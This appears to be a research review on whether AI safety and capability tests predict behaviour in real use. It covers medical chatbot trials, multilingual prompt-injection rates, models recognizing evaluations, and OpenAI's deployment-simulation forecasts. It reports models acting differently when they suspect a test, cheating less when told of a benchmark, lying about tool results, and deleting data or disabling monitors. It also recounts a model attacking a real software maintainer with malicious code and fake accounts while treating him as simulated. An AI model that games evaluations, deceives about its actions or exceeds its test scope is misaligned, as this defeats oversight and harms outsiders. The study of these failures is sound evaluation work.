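Neither of two tests run without human users predicted how people would do. The first used 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark, matched to the conditions in the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to users' accuracy, and scores above 80% sometimes went with user accuracy below 20%. In the second, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients behaved far more uniformly than people: in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. When GPT-4o's simulated users chose the right action ten percentage points more often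 in one scenario than in another, its real users did so only about three points more often. There was no relationship between the two groups' accuracy at naming conditions.

These comparisons are between scenarios, so they don't show whether the model that does best alone also does best with users, and three models are too few to settle that. Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when tested alone and Command R+ least often, but Command R+ mentioned one most often in conversations with users. In the users' final answers, the differences between models were small and uncertain. The trial is therefore strong evidence that rates measured on these models alone didn't carry over to lay users, but it provides little evidence about rankings. Much stronger models have since replaced all three and may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but confirming that would take another trial with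 people.

### Writing down what a benchmark assumes

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, use this trial to argue for BenchmarkCards, a standard form that designers would publish with each benchmark. The designer lists what the benchmark assumes about users and outcomes, and a hospital then checks each assumption against its own situation. Raman and colleagues attribute the 61-point drop, from 95% to 34%, to three assumptions that failed:

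| Assumption | In the evaluation | With patients | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the question | A doctor, in full | A patient, who may leave things out | 12 |
| Form of the exchange | One question, one answer | A conversation | 19 |
| Whose answer counts | The model's | The patient's | 30 |

The split is approximate. In the trial's figures, the drop from the conditions the models mentioned to those users finally named was at least 34 points, and the share given to each assumption can depend on which one an analyst changes first. Raman and colleagues also attribute the last row to human behaviour, such as a patient dismissing a correct warning. Model errors were also part of the cause, since two thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong. A developer could reduce those errors without changing anyone's behaviour.

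The form separates task assumptions, which evaluators can check using conversations, from outcome assumptions, which they can check only by observing what people do. Raman and colleagues suggest testing the task assumptions first. A hospital would collect real patient messages, measure how much performance falls and improve the model if the drop is large. It would run a behavioural study or a randomized trial only after these steps. If the only difference is the mix of requests, reweighting the old results may be enough.

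BenchmarkCards would give buyers a list of variables that might change how well a test predicts, which the Uniform Guidelines never supplied. But a card doesn't show how much each variable matters, and designers can list only the assumptions they have noticed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines based on practice in medicine, economics and other fields. It recommends that researchers define the population they want to draw conclusions about, including whether its members are novices or experts and whether they are used to AI. It warns against convenience samples, samples drawn mainly from rich Western countries, and short artificial tasks. It treats a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and people, rather than about AI in general.

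Bean and colleagues did well on the first of these points by recruiting each group to match the UK's adult population. But all the participants came from an online panel, spoke English and were imagining their symptoms. Frightened patients might describe real symptoms more carefully, or less. The guidelines also set a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. The finding that chatbot users were worse at naming conditions meets this threshold (p < 0.001), but the weaker evidence that GPT-4o made people judge their symptoms to be more urgent does not (p = 0.023).

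### Safety in other languages

Government institutes from several countries have tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, both models scored within about 10 to 15 points of their English results.

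Some results carried over well. The models' average scores in French and English were within about one point of each other, and the Cantonese reviewers found no significant difference in how often responses were unacceptable. But the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override a model's rules or extract a secret.

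Prompt injections succeeded more often in Japanese than in English, with success rates of 63.7% versus 26.3% against one model and 33% versus 23% against the other. The same model was safer in both languages, so a buyer would have chosen correctly from the English test. But the models were about 3 percentage points apart in English and 31 in Japanese. A regulator couldn't have predicted both Japanese rates by multiplying the English rates by a single factor, because the Japanese rate was about 2.4 times the English rate for one model and 1.4 times for the other.

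Scores in other languages are also hard to interpret. When reviewers wrote to one of the models in Cantonese, it answered half the prompts entirely in English. A model can also pass because of poor comprehension. In one French example, a model that was supposed to avoid a topic complied with a request to decode a message about it. It decoded the message incorrectly, so the answer counted as acceptable.

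AI judges add their own errors. On 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable, and the AI judge flagged only 41 of them. It flagged 11 of the other model's 30 unacceptable responses. Relying on the judge would have lowered the measured failure rates from 20% to 10% and from 7.5% to less than 3%, without changing which model ranked higher. Across all the tests, the judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% of English ones. An automated comparison of languages could therefore miss a real difference between them or show one that doesn't exist.

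The network later tested two models as agents, with simulated tools and 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report how often the agents behaved acceptably, which for some tasks meant refusing and for others meant finishing the job safely:

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
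| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

Model A beat Model B in all nine languages tested, so the ranking held, but with two models there is only one pair to rank. The rates were less consistent, with Model A doing best in English and Model B doing 11 points better in French than in English. With 156 tasks, the margin of error on a difference between two languages is about ten points, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

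The Farsi results show why a good score in another language may not last. On fraud tasks, both models did at least 15 points worse in Farsi than in English. But when a harmless task led the agent to a file or web page containing hidden malicious instructions, both did better in Farsi. The reviewers think the models were worse at following the hidden instructions, not more careful. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

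Newer work suggests that poor understanding only partly explains unsafe replies. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less training data, while still answering harmless ones. In several cases, a model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, even though the model seldom refused. In the experiments with tools, information about harm was also present but didn't lead to a refusal.

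*AfriGuard* (2026) measures how often models refuse unsafe prompts in ten African languages. According to a standard automatic evaluator, refusal rates were low in most of these languages and higher when the researchers translated the same prompts into English. Amharic and Swahili were among the few exceptions to the low rates. But the researchers' own evaluator detected more refusals in the African languages, perhaps because it could read longer responses without cutting them off. Part of the apparent safety gap may therefore have been a measurement error. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, guards against such errors by having a native speaker check a sample of the AI judge's decisions.

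None of these studies compares enough models to show whether rankings generally hold across languages. To find out, researchers could give a dozen or more models the same requests in each language, have native speakers score the replies, and correlate the models' scores between languages.

### Other institutions

Whether a response counts as a failure can depend on the institution's country. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese responses found that one prompt about misusing copyrighted work involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping with the request would not have broken Canadian copyright law, so refusing would have been a mistake there.

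Even when institutions agree on the outcome, a model that is accurate at one may be less accurate at another. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, sold them a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from random guessing. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

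The Michigan team may not have defined sepsis exactly as Epic did, which could explain part of the gap. Hospital staff still faced too many false alarms and missed cases. The study is an early example of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which health AI with strong results on past data fails in practice. Because the study covered only one model, it doesn't show whether Epic's figures would have helped a hospital choose between competing products.

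Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits, comparing clinicians who had an assistant built on GPT-4o with clinicians who did not. The assistant checked the clinician's notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

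GPT-4o was also one of the models that failed to help the public in the UK trial. The studies measured different outcomes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the users' different roles could explain much of the contrast. Trained clinicians in Nairobi recorded the symptoms and could judge whether a warning made sense, while the UK participants had no medical training and had to decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe.

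## Whether models behave differently when they recognize a test

Industrial psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, how well people work when they know they are being measured, and typical performance, how well they work on an ordinary day. *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, 1988) compared the two among supermarket cashiers. For typical performance, the stores' checkout equipment recorded how fast cashiers scanned items on normal shifts. For maximum performance, cashiers scanned a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could.

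Cashiers' best speed and everyday speed correlated at .14 among new hires and .32 among experienced cashiers. Even in the experienced group, best speed accounted for only about 10% of the variance in everyday speed. A short test with someone watching mostly measures what people can do, while performance on an ordinary shift also depends on how hard they choose to work.

Before a model is released, evaluators usually have no record of its ordinary use, so they can't tell how much its behaviour in a test depends on its recognizing the test. The direction of the effect is also hard to guess. A model that infers it may be in a safety test may act more carefully, or it may act less carefully on the assumption that nobody can get hurt.

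### Why a larger test does not help

Suppose evaluators send a model the same requests that it will receive in use, so that the only difference is what the model believes. Then

test rate − rate in use = (aₜ − aᵤ) × (f₁ − f₀)

Here aₜ is the share of test runs in which the model believes it is being tested, and aᵤ is the same share in real use. The model's failure rate is f₁ when it believes it is being tested and f₀ when it doesn't. Its overall failure rates in tests and in real use differ only if it holds this belief more often in tests than in real use and fails at a different rate when it does.

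A hypothetical model fails 4% of the time normally and 1% of the time when it classifies a run as a test. If it correctly classifies 90% of test runs and never classifies real use as a test, it will fail 1.3% of the time in the test and 4% of the time in use. A test with 1,000 prompts would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.0%. With 100,000 prompts, the interval would narrow to about 1.2% to 1.4%, which would make the estimate more precise but leave it at about a third of the failure rate in use.

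Rankings can also be wrong. A second model that fails 2% of the time, whether or not it recognizes a test, would look worse than the first in the test but fail half as often in use. Adding other benchmarks wouldn't correct the order if the first model recognized them all, because averaging the results wouldn't remove the bias they share. Spreading prompts over several settings, as in the earlier example, helps only if those settings resemble the ones in use.

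### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

In OpenAI's paper on deployment simulation, Carroll and colleagues used three measures of GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested. For the first, they gave complete transcripts to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. For the other two, they used AI monitors to check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

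| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows that traditional tests are easy to recognize. The detector did about equally well on public and private tests, so it probably wasn't just relying on memorized questions. Its reasoning suggests that it mainly used obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

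But the detector started fresh and was asked directly whether it was seeing a test, while the model that took the test had a task to do. A model that can identify nearly every test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. The second row is more relevant because it counts cases where the model raised the possibility unprompted, which were a minority even in alignment tests. That count could be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

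Carroll and colleagues also measured awareness in simulated deployments, where GPT-5.2 responded to the openings of real past conversations. All three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. Evaluators can therefore make tests much harder to recognize, at least in chat, by starting from real user messages.

Models from companies other than OpenAI also recognize tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found a much higher rate of unprompted suspicion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*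 (凤凰网科技, 2026) also gives this figure.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and neither the thought nor the belief shows that it changed its behaviour. Still, because 96% of runs contained signs of suspicion, evaluators have very little evidence about how the model acts when it suspects nothing. In 100 such runs, only about four would lack these signs. Even if the model behaved well in all four, its failure rate in unsuspecting runs could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Those four runs might also be unusual, for example because the task was too dull to look like a test.

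Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from an automated behavioural audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

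*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) rightly objects that the company published almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. A judge can connect a suspicion to a choice that the model would have made anyway, and the 43% could include cases where suspicion made the model either more or less careful. The post distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model suspects a test. In the formula above, an invariant model has equal values of f₁ and f₀, so its test results would carry over however often it recognized tests.

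### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can't tell how much test awareness affects behaviour by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, because a strange or dangerous situation might cause both the suspicion and the behaviour. They get better evidence by changing only what they tell the model about whether it is being tested.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

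| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 both with and without the line, so a buyer would choose the same model either way. But Fable 5.1 cheats more than seven times as often as Fable 5.2 with the line, and less than twice as often without it. A test that both models recognized would therefore greatly exaggerate how much Anthropic had reduced cheating between versions.

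The post calls its results very tentative, and the experiment covers a single environment with an unusually blunt announcement. The post's other tests give the results some support, though. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the environments designed to elicit cheating, but did cheat on an ordinary coding benchmark task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

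Part of that gap could arise because the test cases were harder than the real ones. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment on the tests themselves. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but success rose substantially when the agent was told the test's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

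An agent might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence. If it came across a locked file, it would look for a way around the lock to show that it could finish the job, even though it would have stopped and asked if it were working for a real user. The same agent might stop at once if it guessed that the test was about respecting restrictions.

This may also explain why one line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since the line revealed both that there was a benchmark and that it measured behaviour. If so, the two results are more consistent than they seem. Evaluators should then record what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects one, because a single "awareness" rate combines beliefs that change behaviour in opposite directions.

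### An attack on a real person during a test

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 caused trouble outside a test because it treated a real person as part of the exercise. AISI had given it a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was then standard for these tests, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

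The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker compromises software that a target might use. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. The maintainer was not part of the test, but the model had described the people it was targeting as "personas".

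Mythos 5 may have attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, using a summary of its work so far. They edited the summary to include up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing.

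When asked separately with about four of the edits in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every replay. This fell to 3 of 25 replays only when the researchers also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and the true rate after such an instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

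Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model used motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited evidence that proved nothing, such as a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument across the models they tested, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If they are right, the model believed it was in a simulation partly because it planned to attack, and correcting that belief would do little to prevent the attack.

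The replay also shows the mismatch between what models say and what they do that appeared when models got tools. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models. With either question, an evaluator who interviewed Mythos 5 about the situation would have formed a much better opinion of it than one who watched it work.

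### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a one-off by building 100 simulated cyber challenges with a similar temptation and running eight models through them several times. The tool results were fabricated, and they also counted how often each model wrote this in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
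|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Awareness of being tested could bias these results in either direction. GPT-6 Astra nearly always stated that its tools were fake, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet, and its 32% attack rate may be too high. The attacks still broke its instructions. The newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs but identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer models' low attack rates may therefore underestimate how often they would attack in real use.

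Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether Anthropic's later models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. If Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, and never attacked when it suspected a test, it would have to recognize the test in 99.5% of runs to bring the attack rate down from 60% to 0.3%. In AISI's other test, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs. Recognition at that rate would still leave Mythos 5.1 with an attack rate of 2.4%. By this rough calculation, some of the improvement is probably real, unless these models recognize nearly every test and often don't write it down.

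A score of zero can have other causes too. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reasons it gave were practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack in a setting where doing so was easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so its score of 8% could also be an underestimate.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to disregard bad behaviour when a model says its surroundings are fake, because models also say this when their surroundings are real. They cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for internal use of its models, or 7,600 cases in a million runs. A model that acts recklessly when it believes it is in a simulation could do real damage in such cases, as Mythos 5 nearly did. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves more doubt, because the suspicion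 may have caused it and will usually be absent in ordinary use.

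## How well safety tests before release predict behaviour in use

A developer can check directly whether a safety test predicts behaviour in use by writing down a forecast, releasing the model and counting what happens. OpenAI has done this for ChatGPT. Carroll and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave by giving it the openings of real conversations people had with its predecessor. Under this method, called deployment simulation, GPT-5.2's suspicion of being tested stayed close to its level in real use.

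### How the simulation works

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions) decides whether each reply is a violation. The share of violations is the forecast.
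5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Because the requests come from real use, their mix is already roughly right and doesn't need the reweighting described in the hospital example.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and most of the other nine involve deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

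The forecasts for the earlier models are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20 and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made its main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but finished them after the model was in use.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

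The table gives violations per 100,000 replies for eight of the 20 categories. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
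| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so a forecast of 10 would typically go with an actual rate of about 7 or 15. The best forecast was within 5% of the actual rate of lying about tools, which had tripled. The worst was for calculator hacking, which had also tripled. That forecast was 21 times too low and implied that the problem had nearly gone away.

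For a regulator, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The forecasts for the 11 disallowed-content categories add up to about 222 violations per 100,000 replies, while the actual rates add up to about 312. A regulator who doubled every forecast to be safe would still have underestimated the rate in a quarter of the 20 categories.

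### Against tests built from difficult prompts

OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of prompts from past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Failure rates on these prompts are very different from failure rates in use, as OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but only 0.06% of its replies in actual use counted as harassment.

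Such a test could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one. In the disallowed-content categories that both methods cover, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, including those with no difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

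The simulation's whole lead comes from three changes in extremism and two in violent wrongdoing. Every model tested had a perfect score on the difficult extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change and missed all three extremism changes. The two methods gave the same answer in the other eight cases. Part of the gap between 92% and 54% therefore reflects a saturated test, which OpenAI could replace with a harder one. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than chance (8 of 14 correct for the simulation and 9 of 14 for the prompts).

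A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation forecasts. In 12 of the 27 comparisons, the simulated rates of the old and new models differed by a factor of at least 1.5. The actual rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of those 12, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. This is decent evidence that forecasts of large changes are worth acting on, though most of the comparisons are retrospective.

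Carroll and colleagues also compared the two methods' estimates of actual rates. They converted each difficult-prompt score into a rate with a formula:

log(rate in use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

They fitted α and β separately for each category using only three earlier models, so the estimates are fragile. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

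The simulation was closer in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the original forecasts, made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

### Against assuming that nothing changes

It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The study's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict better than this assumption, and the data don't support it (p = 0.66).

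The test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number of violations among them. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average, which depends mostly on the common kinds of misbehaviour. Its worse score on fabricated facts cancelled out its better score on lying about tools, and its worse score on calculator hacking then pushed its average above the other method's.

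The result is sensitive to individual figures. Because of a copying error, the registered analysis listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With that error, the simulation had the better average, though the difference was still not significant (p = 0.20).

Over all 20 categories, the simulation and the assumption that rates would not change both had a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI puts more weight on the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least that factor. The simulation's estimates were closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of those 11, but in only 3 of the other 9. Much of this difference follows from how the categories were divided, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less than that in the second.

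The better argument for the simulation is that it can warn developers of a change, which they would miss if they assumed there would be none. It predicted that lies about tools would increase, and they tripled. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, and it tripled instead.

### Why a correlation of 0.91 says little about models

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation mostly reflects differences between categories. For GPT-5.4, the most common category was about 150 times as frequent as the rarest, while the typical category had changed by a factor of only about 1.5 since GPT-5.2. Any forecast that put fabricated facts near the top and extremism near the bottom would therefore correlate well with the actual rates. Adding much weaker models to a leaderboard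 raises correlations in the same way, by widening the range of scores.

The published rates for GPT-5.4 make it possible to separate the two:

| Comparison, on a logarithmic scale | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forecast rates and actual rates | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2's old rates and GPT-5.4's actual rates | 0.87 |
| Forecast change and actual change since GPT-5.2 | 0.39 |
| The same, leaving out calculator hacking | 0.73 |

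Reusing the old model's rates gives almost the same correlation as the simulation. The third row is more relevant to a release decision, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.71. Its correlation is weak largely because of one bad forecast, as the last row shows, but nobody could have known beforehand which forecast to leave out. Both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates, so errors in those rates could inflate the last two correlations.

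### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Carroll and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations, once it had some:

forecast / actual rate = (simulation on old conversations / simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations / actual rate)

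The first factor measures the effect of the change in what users asked, since everything else stays the same. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the requests match those in real use.

Differences between the test environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so these differences must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this.

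This is encouraging because a developer can measure that kind of error before a release, by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with rates the developer already knows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that such a check, using GPT-5.5, had a median error of a factor of 1.2, and that most of the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance.

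OpenAI now also forecasts changes by comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models, so that a bias affecting both equally cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a forecast of almost no change, and the actual rate rose by only 13%. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 would have wrongly suggested a sharp drop. The bias doesn't cancel out if the simulated environment distorts only the new model's behaviour, for example because that model uses a tool more often.

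Changes in what users asked may have mattered little because the GPT-5 models are so alike. Carroll and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with very different abilities. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, partly because OpenAI kept updating the system prompt. The researchers think starting from the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

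### Later models and coding agents

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when it still called the method experimental and said its biases were sometimes significant. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates. GPT-5.4 therefore appears to be the only release with published forecasts that a team finalised before seeing the outcomes and then checked against them.

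For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the increase did not materially change the model's risk. These were the only two statistically significant changes, but OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories. Testing ten categories this way would produce about one false alarm on average.

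Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely repeat a past task on live systems. OpenAI has another model make up the tools' responses. In a study of about 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees, a judge model tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the tool simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in these simulations and in real use. This shows that the simulated environment was realistic for a model already in use. Carroll and colleagues also present forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no actual rates to compare them with.

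OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 such tasks. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times and GPT-6 Astra 34 times, a reduction of 53% (95% interval roughly 30% to 69%). The judge picked Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was a little less convincing than before. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI treats the result more as evidence about use inside the company than about use by customers.

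A model can misbehave rarely in ordinary work but much more often in an unusual situation. Astra's 34 flags amount to 0.06% of tasks. In the same document, OpenAI reports that AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Replaying employees' coding tasks would not have revealed this unless some of them resembled such a challenge, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

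### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each answer about 100,000 conversations and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, two to three years before the use they were meant to predict.

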